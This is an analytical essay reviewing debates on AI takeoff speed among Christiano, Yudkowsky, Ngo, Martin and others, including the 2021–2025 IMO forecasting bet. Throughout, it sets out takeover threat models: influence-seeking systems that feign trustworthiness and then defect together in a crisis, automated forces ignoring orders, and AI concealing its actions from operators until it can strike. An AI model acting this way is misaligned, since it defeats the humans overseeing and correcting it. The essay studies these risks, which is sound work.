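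The label "slow takeoff" has annoyed many people, and one post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Christiano meant nearly the opposite of what readers tend to hear, which is a forecast that powerful AI is a long way off. Suppose superintelligence arrives on some fixed date. If takeoff is sudden, the world looks fairly normal until just before then, whereas if it is slow, weaker AI has already been transforming the world for years, so the large effects come sooner. Yudkowsky objected, in a long exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), that the date isn't fixed, and that people who expect slow takeoffs usually expect AI's big effects to come later, counting from today. That seems right about what those people expect, but it doesn't change what Christiano's term means.

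Later gradualists forecast similar speeds. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes in about three years from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but too dangerous to ski down. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo remarked that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view, so even settling his argument with Yudkowsky might change little about safety work.

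Christiano still gave a fast takeoff, by his own definition, about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Why Christiano expected no jump

Christiano's main argument has two premises. First, because it is easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, someone will have a slightly less capable AI before anyone has an incredibly capable one. Second, the slightly less capable AI would affect the economy and military power almost as much. If both hold, the world will have changed enormously before any system can take it over. Christiano thought this pattern had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

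He also argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. Similarly, before anyone could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less on a smaller but still large military advantage and used it to take the would-be conqueror's resources.

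Most of the essay answers particular arguments for a jump:

| Argument for a jump | Christiano's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Humans have vastly more impact than chimpanzees, with similar brains. | Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers will select for it throughout. |
| General AI may depend on one missing insight. | Technologies rarely work that way, and AI has so far depended on key insights relatively little. |
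| General AI will arrive as a by-product of other work. | People will see it coming and invest heavily. |
| Past some threshold of generality, a system can learn anything. | Developers will give up other qualities to get generality early, so AI will cross the threshold while it is still weak. |
| Powerful AI will spread through the economy instantly. | Somewhat weaker AI will take an intermediate time to spread. |
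| Output will leap when AI replaces the last human in a process. | By then the last humans will be adding only a little. |
| AI will improve itself. | AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. |

Christiano's last answer is compatible with AI speeding up AI research. He told Yudkowsky that at some point AI would double the pace of the entire field, and that the next doubling might take only six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a single year. That would be an intelligence explosion by the definition used here, though one produced by a whole industry. The catastrophes he went on to describe are "without an explosion" only in the sense that they don't require a single system to improve itself and leave everyone else behind.

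Christiano expected this process to start gently because he thought AI would overtake human researchers as a source of progress when it was about as fast as they were. People would not wait until AI could double its abilities in ten seconds before letting it do research. He therefore expected AI at the crossover to take about a year to become twice as useful, rather than a few weeks. But he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds.

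At about the same time, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, by the research group AI Impacts, reviewed the arguments for a jump and found none of them very compelling. It also said that a takeover with no sudden jump anywhere is possible but "seems less likely". If so, anyone persuaded by Christiano about takeoff should worry less about an AI takeover, unless he could explain how a gradual one would happen.

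### Two gradual catastrophes

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive lead, was probably wrong, and he offered two others.

The first starts from the fact that machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at achieving whatever people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes. Companies, police forces and governments already tend to pursue what they can measure, and much more powerful optimization would widen the gap between those measures and what people want. Profit, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for serving customers until the most effective ways to raise it are manipulating them and capturing the regulator.

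For a while people notice these failures and patch them with better measures and new rules. As the system grows more complicated, they need AI to do the patching, and they have to judge that AI by measurable results too. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, so thoughtful observers can disagree about whether anything is wrong, and they may never all agree that something is. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In this version humanity may well survive, but with very little say over what happens next.

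The second catastrophe begins with how training selects systems. If some of the systems a training process tries out seek influence, for whatever reason, they will score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to get more influence. Testing for trustworthiness then partly selects for systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Christiano didn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He thought it very plausible that it would do so by default, because many goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target.

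These systems behave well as long as good behaviour benefits them. Society gradually gives them more of its work, until it could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. Their incentives then change, because they have more to gain from whatever follows a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano guessed that the collapse would come during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems misbehave, this puts other systems in conditions they never met in training, and the failures cascade. Afterwards people face many capable systems that they can't get rid of. He called this "going out with a bang", though he also described a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

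Both stories follow the bare argument for existential risk, with some of its steps altered. AI still has to outperform people at the things that bring power, but no single AI has to dominate, since the ability can be spread over millions of systems, and it needn't arrive in a sudden leap. In the whimper, the goals go wrong because people train systems on measurable stand-ins for what they care about. These systems needn't want power for themselves, though Christiano has said he didn't mean the story to be about narrow AIs that aren't agents. In the bang, the desire for influence plays the role that instrumental convergence played in Bostrom's argument. In both stories, humans lose control by delegating it to AI systems, and they can't get it back because everything they would use to do so runs on those same systems.

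### What takes the place of speed

Bostrom relied on a fast final stage of takeoff to explain why nobody stops the AI. Christiano had to explain why people with years of warning would also fail to stop it, and much of his answer is competition. He has said that competitive pressure to develop AI is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. If property were perfectly secure, anyone worried about AI could keep their land and resources and stay out of the competition. Bostrom left open whether property rights would hold in a world of many AIs. Christiano described how they might fail while remaining in law, as automated advisers deceive owners and police forces optimize the crime statistics.

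Competition can also discourage harmful AI, since customers avoid products that cheat them and no firm wants an AI that steals from it. But Christiano argues that competition punishes only the cheating that people can detect, so this objection is strongest where checking is easy and AI is not much better at deceiving people than people are at detecting deception.

In Bostrom's scenario, an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage by becoming stronger than everyone else. Christiano's systems never have to overpower anybody, because people give them control of the power stations, the trading desks and the army, and come to depend on them. A longer takeoff could even make this dependence worse, since society would have more time to forget how to manage without the systems.

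Christiano's scenario has many systems failing together instead of a single system acting alone, and this seems the weakest part of his account. Rival firms and states build the systems, so it isn't obvious why they would all fail together. They might share flaws because their makers use similar training methods. An influence-seeking system would also do better to defect when others do, since people can shut down a lone defector. But the same reasoning implies that some systems will misjudge when to defect and get caught, which gives people warning shots and time to use them. Christiano would reply that a clumsy response to warning shots teaches the remaining systems to hide better. His scenario doesn't settle whether a careful response would work, which is an empirical question about training.

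Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that both problems get worse when progress is faster and that a fast takeoff could be a key risk factor, but that he would be scared even with several years. Fast takeoff therefore raises the risk in his argument, but he doesn't need it as a premise to conclude that there is a serious risk of losing control for good. Several years is still short, however. The whimper scenario could play out over decades, because it doesn't depend on speed. The bang scenario is harder to defend over decades, because people could study many small failures in that time.

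The two scenarios show that Christiano thought gradual takeoffs were dangerous. His numbers are consistent with this but don't prove it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he put the expected loss from AI alignment problems at 10 to 20 per cent of humanity's potential, and close to 100 per cent if people failed at alignment as badly as possible. If, contrary to his view, a gradual takeoff carried no risk, and the chance of a fast takeoff were 30 per cent, the average loss in a fast takeoff would have to be between 33 and 67 per cent to produce his total. Those figures aren't absurd, so his total could have come from fast takeoffs alone.

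Ngo, in his own 2020 report, used Christiano's scenario as an alternative to takeover by a single AI.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds* and then argued with Christiano about it. He first objected that Christiano's definition of fast takeoff left out his actual view. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth leaping from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky mainly expected ordinary growth of about 5 per cent a year until the moment when "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If the AI's conversion of the solar system counts as the first one-year doubling of world output, he was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would precede it, so the definition correctly classes his view as fast takeoff. But it measures takeoff by economic growth, which he thought would show nothing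 until the end. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more generally against using world output as such a measure.

Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend because he thought law and bureaucracy held it back much more than a lack of intelligence did. He argued that a vaccine takes about a day to design and years to get approved for sale, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. Similarly, if building houses is illegal, it will be illegal for AIs too. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, chips and mining equipment leave plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely that every jurisdiction in the world would refuse to build.

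Yudkowsky's second complaint was that smooth inputs don't guarantee smooth outputs. In his example, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it would risk getting caught. An AI that can hide everything will strike, though it is only slightly more capable and may come only hours later. He made a similar point about self-improvement by comparing it to a nuclear reactor. If each fission causes on average 0.999 further fissions, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.001, the reaction grows without limit.

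The concealment example is strong, but it isn't really an objection to Christiano's account of catastrophe, in which influence-seeking systems also cooperate until cooperating no longer benefits them and then all change at once. Both of them thought AI's behaviour might change suddenly even if its abilities grew steadily. The reactor example is weaker. With a multiplication factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 generations to double. In a bomb, that many generations pass almost instantly, but if a generation of AI improvement took a week, doubling would take more than thirteen years. As with Bostrom's equation, the speed depends on how long each round takes, and here it also depends on how far past the threshold the system goes.

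Yudkowsky and Christiano spent longest discussing chimpanzees. Yudkowsky observed that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10 per cent of the impact, which contradicts the second premise of Christiano's main argument. Christiano explained that evolution was not optimizing for that kind of impact. He argued that the qualities a process optimizes change smoothly, while others can change abruptly. Since AI developers will be optimizing for usefulness, usefulness should rise smoothly.

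Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI *might* follow a different curve from evolution, then treats the smooth curve as the default without deriving it. He also saw evolution as evidence about how minds work. Adding rather few genes turned an animal that could handle the problems chimpanzees face into one that could eventually build nuclear plants, so some small design changes must bring many abilities at once. AI developers could find such a change by accident too.

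I think each of them showed that the other's inference was less secure than it looked. The chimpanzee case shows that such jumps are possible, but it doesn't show whether developers who are trying hard to make useful systems will find the small change early, while their systems are too weak for it to matter much, or late, when it would be decisive. Ngo, who set out to criticize Christiano's answer on this point, said he had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff as a result.

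They also disagreed about whether rivals would leave any big opportunity unexploited. Christiano said that AlphaGo had jumped ahead at Go because a large laboratory had entered a field previously left to individual programmers, and that nothing like it could happen in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky replied that money doesn't spread itself evenly over every promising idea. He said that plenty of people were spending money on travelling machines when the Wright brothers built theirs, and that the AI that ends the world might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a huge industry.

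But Yudkowsky didn't think takeoff speed mattered much to the risk. He described a world in which crude AI doubles the economy over four years before anyone builds the dangerous kind, and commented, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." At least in that passage, he was willing to give up the claim of a sudden takeoff and still predict extinction. Christiano still expected a gradual takeoff in 2022, when he replied to Yudkowsky's list of AI dangers.

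### The olympiad forecast

Christiano wanted to test his view against Yudkowsky's by betting, and offered to bet on almost anything. But they struggled to find a question on which they differed before the predicted catastrophe. Yudkowsky summed up his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano also expected current trends to continue for the time being, so they kept making the same near-term predictions. In November 2021 they found one disagreement, about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

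Christiano first gave AI a 4 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He raised his estimate to 8 per cent after looking through past papers and finding that four correct answers out of six were enough for gold more often than he had remembered. Yudkowsky said at least 16 per cent. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in a February 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the olympiad had to reach gold, under the contest's time limits, in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. He separately gave AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

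The deadline was slightly unclear because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", which might have allowed a late attempt. In a comment on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would judge the matter by systems built before the July 2025 contest. At one point, traders there put the chance of gold at 45 per cent.

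On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had achieved a gold-medal score on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, without tools or internet access, and that the method wasn't specific to the task. Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025) notes that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. The result made the earlier confusion irrelevant. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. His 4 per cent forecast about the hardest problem held up, since problem 6 counted as the hardest that year.

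Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result was one bit of evidence in his favour. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano cautioned that neither had thought about the question very carefully. Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, giving it well below a 50 per cent chance.

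The result is even weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had written in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on the smooth scaling of machine learning. But in the same post he said the result would hardly bear on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The second judgement seems better, because the forecast was about whether AI would reach a certain level by a certain date, which could happen through either rapid, steady progress or a sudden jump.

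The intermediate results look more gradual. In early 2022 OpenAI had a system that could solve two olympiad problems. Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and AI systems reached gold in 2025. By Christiano's own account, public progress in mathematics had come near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he had badly underestimated the pace. He had also expected that if an AI did win gold, it would probably be a more traditional theorem prover in a lucky year, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that need a fresh idea. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks in July 2026, including on the hardest problem.

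## Ngo's report (2020): speed as one of four factors

While Christiano was working out how a gradual takeoff could end badly, others who shared his worry re-examined the older case for existential risk from AI. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk to a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good), Garfinkel complained that nearly all the published argument for existential accidents with AI was in Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. That argument tended to follow one pattern, in which a single system makes a massive jump in ability over a short time, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal single-handedly in ways they never intended.

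Ben Garfinkel was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He saw no clear reason to expect such a jump, and referred his listeners to Grace and Christiano. He also thought the pattern had the order wrong. In machine learning, developers usually start by supplying a goal or some kind of feedback, and training then makes the system more capable. Systems trained this way already do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so it wasn't obvious to him why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

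The order matters because, if a system learns its goals while it is weak and progress is gradual, people can notice its faults before it becomes powerful. Garfinkel made this argument in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said his concerns were not decisive, and he was still fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance, partly because he guessed that fewer than a hundred people were doing it with a focus on the very long term. But he warned against "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing.

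### Had the argument moved?

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, an essay begun at the same institute, Adamczewski (2019) argued that the reasons had changed. On his reading, Bostrom's book assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive through a discontinuous jump by one system, and this assumption supports three steps of the argument: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely.

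He seems right about the second and third. As a comment under Adamczewski's essay points out, without a jump we would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive people and fail. The first is less clear. Like Adamczewski, AI Impacts says in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. But Bostrom's worked example of a decisive lead needs only a final stretch shorter than the gap between the first two projects, which either a steadily accelerating trend or a break in the trend could produce.

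Adamczewski then looked at the arguments that had replaced the older case. Christiano and Grace still focused on alignment without assuming a jump, but he found them noncommittal on whether the resulting harm would be existential. Others worried instead that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values. These arguments don't depend on a jump either, but he thought the harms were rarely existential in scale. They were also less detailed than Bostrom's argument.

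The same commenter explained what changes without the jump. An AI must be far ahead of the next-best AI to have a decisive strategic advantage, but in Christiano's story AIs only have to be far ahead of people, even if a thousand of them are equally capable. His concern about this version of the argument was that people might fix the misalignment while the systems are still weak. He answered that an early system may be hard to fix but still "aligned enough" to be useful, so its owners will keep using it. Another commenter was confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough, but was less sure about shorter ones. He imagined decades of worsening accidents, each becoming a political quarrel, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with safety.

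Richard Ngo, who worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and later on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, had reached a related conclusion by asking around. At a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks) he was struck by how much people's reasons for worrying differed. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he sorted them into six, any one of which a person could believe without the others. He didn't necessarily endorse them all. Only one depends squarely on speed:

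| Argument | What goes wrong | Where speed comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximisers are dangerous | An AI optimizing hard for the wrong goal seizes control | Essential: after human level, its intelligence rises too quickly for anyone to correct it |
| Target loading | Nobody knows how to make an agent that tries to do what its makers want | Not mentioned |
| Prosaic alignment | AIs built without any new understanding of intelligence outcompete people, and their values diverge from ours | No jump, but AIs dominate the economy soon after reaching human level |
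| Human safety | No person or committee could hold absolute power for ages without its values going wrong | Not mentioned |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | AI invents weapons, or ways to control people, that humans use badly | Worse if inventions outrun global coordination |
| Large impacts | AI will change the world enormously, and humans will no longer be the most intelligent species | Not needed |

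Ngo also mentioned speed in an aside to the last row, as a reason for hope. He guessed that AI would develop faster than industry did, so power would be more concentrated during the transition, and anyone trying to influence the long-term outcome would have a better chance.

Ngo thought the number of arguments was weak evidence against their quality, since a field that keeps its conclusions while its reasons change may be choosing its reasons to fit its conclusions. As a counterargument, he gave a comparison he credits to Beth Barnes. People worried about nuclear weapons before they existed might have feared deliberate use, an accident, a runaway chain reaction or political upheaval. They would have been right to worry, even though they disagreed about why. A comment under the same post suggests a more innocent possibility, that people had misread the original arguments and only the emphasis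 had changed.

The fullest reply to the charge came from Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020). Martin was answering the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had said on a podcast that the newer arguments shared little with Bostrom's except their conclusion. Martin argued that confidence in a *discontinuous* takeoff had fallen, but that nearly everyone still expected a fast one. Both those who expected a discontinuity and those who didn't thought progress would be very rapid once AI reached roughly human level in all the relevant respects, and they disagreed about what would happen before then. He added a second curve to Bostrom's takeoff diagram, in which progress speeds up steadily before human level. If building AI is equally hard in both cases, this curve reaches superintelligence earlier than Bostrom's, because weaker AI helps with development along the way.

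Martin also distinguished recursive self-improvement from discontinuity. An AI better than humans at everything relevant could improve itself quickly, but this shows only that progress must be fast by then. The argument for a jump needs the further assumption that self-improvement switches on suddenly, so that systems just below some threshold soon stop improving while systems just above it continue.

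He was right about the forecast, and it is a useful correction, but it leaves most of Adamczewski's complaint standing. Adamczewski was asking what the conclusion rests on. Christiano could agree that a superhuman AI dropped into a world with no other AIs would improve itself explosively, and still deny that any AI will ever find itself in such a world. Martin thinks the conditional claim, together with the orthogonality thesis, is enough to make alignment worth attention. That is a good deal weaker than Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the plausible default. (Carlsmith gave his own answer to the charge the following year.)

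### Where Ngo's core argument stops

Ngo ended his 2019 post by asking for clearer statements of the basic ideas. In September 2020 he published one, *AGI safety from first principles*, a report in several parts on the Alignment Forum. Its main argument, about the intelligence, agency and goals of future AIs, leads to a world with AGIs that are more capable than humans and have different goals, but it doesn't show that they would gain power. Ngo says at the start of the part called "Control" that loss of control depends on additional predictions about how the transition will go.

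Ngo imagines a modern human sent back to the Stone Age, who would know far more than anyone else alive. He very much doubts that this person could take over the world, because they could be in only one place at a time, couldn't send messages quickly, might die in an accident, and would have hardly any infrastructure to use. An AGI differs, he argues, because it is software that is cheap to copy once trained, and a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could buy or hack the hardware for thousands of copies.

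Ngo argues that intelligence brings power through large-scale coordination and new technology, as it did for our species. If misaligned AGIs are collectively much better at both than all humans and aligned AGIs combined, we should expect them to end up with most of the resources. But he also argues that taking over the world is very hard, since people in power usually act when they see their position eroding, and problems become easier to think about once they are concrete. He thinks neither of these general arguments settles the matter.

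He then divides the possible disasters into two kinds. In Christiano's, humans gradually lose control to many AIs. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's, a single AGI gains power through technological breakthroughs largely outside the economy. Ngo thinks it very likely that some future technologies would give a decisive strategic advantage to an actor who alone possessed them. The plausibility of a takeover by a single AGI therefore depends on whether AI develops fast enough for one system to acquire such technologies before any other.

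Which disaster is the greater threat, and whether we avoid both, depends on four further factors: how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their deployment, and how well people coordinate. Ngo thinks the realistic target is for people to keep control by their own efforts until AIs are much better than humans at safety research, provided that those AIs are aligned and their research goes into building their successors.

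### More or less than δ

Ngo defines the takeoff period as the time AGIs take to get from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. This excludes the period before human level, when Christiano expected much of the upheaval to come. Ngo thinks that in the long run the length of takeoff depends mainly on the returns to smarter researchers, because AGIs will eventually do nearly all AI research. He asks whether raising an AGI's intelligence by some amount δ would improve the best successor it can build by more or less than δ.

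The wording goes back to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" holds that, among systems of a certain class, a gain of δ in a system's intelligence brings a gain of δ in the systems it can design. Suppose the first gain is 10 points, and each gain produces the next one at a constant ratio:

| | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
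| Second gain | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Third gain | 6.4 | 10 | 14.4 |
| Tenth gain | 1.3 | 10 | 51.6 |
| Total after ten rounds | 44.6 | 100 | 259.6 |
| Total if the rounds never end | 50 | unlimited | unlimited |

If the first round of improvement yields a gain of 10 and each later round yields 0.8 times the gain of the one before, the total gain can't exceed 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50, however much more effort the AGIs put in. If the multiplier is 1.2, the total passes 250 after ten rounds and keeps growing. A fairly small difference in returns therefore determines whether the improvement is modest or explosive.

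The speed also depends on how long each round takes, as in Bostrom's equation. Ten rounds at a ratio of 1.2 could last half a century or ten weeks. Smarter systems might work faster, and then even a ratio of 1 can be enough. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, any number of rounds fits into ten years.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives real figures for the reactor comparison he later used against Christiano. In the pile where Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made critical reaction in December 1942, the multiplication factor was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. Had the others reached 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of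 a second. (Yudkowsky offers the pile as a simple process to start from, and says he isn't arguing by analogy.)

Whether the successor gains "more than δ" also depends partly on the choice of scale. Suppose every ten points on the scale stand for a doubling of some real ability, such as the number of research problems a system can solve in a month. If each round adds ten points, the ratio of successive gains is 1 on the scale, but the gains in problems solved are 1, 2, 4 and so on, a ratio of 2. For the risk argument, we would want a scale that tracks what the system can do in the world.

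### The hominid argument

Ngo supports a ratio above 1 by quoting a passage on human ancestry from Yudkowsky's paper. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence took exponentially more effort than the last, we would expect the later stretch to have been far longer. People have also never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth curve should be well above ours.

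In the paper, this passage supports the most explosive of three positions. The opposite extreme is what Yudkowsky calls the intelligence fizzle, in which returns grow as the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, a million units of work bring a gain of about 13.8. Reinvesting that gain brings the work to 1,000,013.8 units and raises the return by roughly a hundred-thousandth of a unit. The middle position, which he attributes to Hanson, is that AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Yudkowsky leans toward the explosion, but in a footnote he calls the hominid argument "incredibly oversimplified" and refers readers to a longer analysis that he says reaches about the same conclusion.

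The argument assumes that selection for intelligence was about equally strong in both periods. Martin, extending Christiano's answer about chimpanzees, doubts this. If selection was stronger in the later period, intelligence may have become harder to improve even though the two periods were equally long. Martin raised this point against the idea of a sudden jump, but it is at least as strong an objection to this argument.

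Evidence from computing looks less favourable to a high ratio. The philosopher David Thorstad's paper against the singularity hypothesis (roughly, the claim that self-improving AI will bring about an intelligence explosion) draws on work by Thompson and colleagues. They found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Had intelligence kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. But these figures are about hardware, and an AGI doing research would also be improving the algorithms. The problem with units also arises here, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the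 stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds.

Ngo considered the hominid argument a strong reason to think that progress will eventually become much faster than it is now, but he was much less confident about when. The feedback might make little difference until AGIs were already superintelligent, in which case the takeoff period, as he defines it, would still be quite slow. Grace had raised a similar doubt about Bostrom's crossover, and Ngo doesn't resolve it.

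### Fast without a jump

Ngo also gives some evidence for a short takeoff. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, each spent a long time in development and then went rapidly from top amateur to superhuman play. Like Yudkowsky, he cites the short evolutionary distance from chimpanzees to people, and he adds that an AGI could scale up its hardware far more easily than our ancestors could grow their brains. However, none of the game-playing systems did research on its successor, so their progress shows how quickly training can take a system past the human range in one domain but provides little evidence about feedback.

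Ngo lists three arguments against the more extreme scenarios, in which AI leaps ahead before it has had any transformative effect. First, many competing researchers will be trying to build general abilities into their systems and will gradually get better at it, so nobody is likely to find an easy improvement that everyone else has missed. (Cultural evolution may have been such an improvement for our ancestors, which would explain why it took them so far so quickly.) Second, computing power, which some people regard as the main driver of AI progress, grows fairly continuously. Third, most technologies have improved continuously, as chess programs did over several decades.

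Martin's post illustrates the third argument with historical examples. Early guns were worse than crossbows, the arquebus was better in some ways and worse in others, and muskets and rifles followed, so progress looked smooth overall even though each invention was new. Powered flight arrived abruptly because few people were working on it, which let the Wright brothers make several breakthroughs in a short time, and because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction doesn't happen until many pieces are in place, however much money people spend. AI now attracts far too much effort to resemble flight, so the question is whether general intelligence has a similar threshold to nuclear weapons. Martin thought nobody could say without knowing how AGI would work.

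AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in technological progress. It found ten events that were robustly equivalent to more than a century of progress at earlier rates on at least one interesting measure, and another 53 that were smaller or less robust. A list of exceptions doesn't show how common jumps are, but the group separately judged that the chance of any particular large discontinuity is low by default.

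Ngo remarks that his three arguments all allow progress to be continuous and to keep accelerating as AI does more of the research. They therefore count against a discontinuous takeoff but hardly at all against a fast one, and they don't rule out a concentrated one. Martin quotes a scenario with no break in trend, in which the leading companies stop publishing and one of them starts out a year ahead. Spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. By then innovation is 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so six months equal 15 to 150 years at that earlier pace. The scenario's author thought a takeover by the leader was reasonably likely, though perhaps still not probable.

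Continuity may still matter a lot for safety work. If each generation of AI is only slightly stronger than the last, people and weaker AIs can supervise each new one, and Martin thinks this could work even if the whole process is quick. Supervision would probably fail across a large jump. Martin nevertheless ranked the length of a takeoff above its smoothness. A commenter disagreed, arguing that smoothness determines which research agendas can work at all, while elapsed time makes little difference to them.

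### What speed does to the other three factors

Ngo treats speed as one factor among four, but two of the others depend on it.

Transparency means being able to understand and predict what a system thinks and does. If people could see that an AI was planning treachery, they could shut it down before it acted. Following the researcher Evan Hubinger, Ngo describes three ways to achieve this: building tools to examine a trained network, rewarding systems in training for being understandable, and designing systems that are easy to interpret from the start. Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But neuroscientists can study the same kind of brain for decades. If the most advanced AI systems change rapidly, tools made for one kind may soon be useless for the next.

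A slower takeoff also leaves more versions of AI to compare. If AIs slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, that is clear evidence that more intelligent ones will too. Like Bostrom in his account of the treacherous turn, Ngo sees a limit to this evidence, because an AI may realise that treachery wouldn't work yet as soon as it realises treachery is possible.

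Of the other three factors, coordination depends most directly on speed. Ngo says that it will be much easier to build a consensus if AI passes human level over decades rather than weeks or months, particularly if weaker systems misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic in stronger ones. But he doesn't expect people to coordinate well by default, and points out that they have not dealt adequately with global warming even though it is well documented and gradually getting worse. A commenter on the report goes further and objects to the picture of "us" against the AIs. The commenter expects people to want AGIs as allies against other people, and to take risks and remove safeguards because they expect their rivals to do the same, and so thinks we can count on active conflict.

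Constrained deployment, the remaining factor, depends much less on speed. Developers could run an AGI on secure hardware and allow it only approved actions, such as answering questions. Ngo thinks this is safer but less likely, because a competitive market would more plausibly put an AGI assistant on almost everyone's phone. A slow takeoff doesn't remove that commercial pressure and may give it more time to have an effect.

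### Removing the fast takeoff

If AI took thirty years to get from human level to superintelligence, Ngo's argument that AGIs could be misaligned would be unaffected, since it doesn't rely on speed. A disaster in which a single AGI seizes control through its own breakthroughs would be much less plausible, because he treats rapid development as the key factor behind it. Strictly, that disaster requires only a concentrated takeoff, and a slow takeoff could still be concentrated if someone kept a long lead, but he gives no independent reason to expect that.

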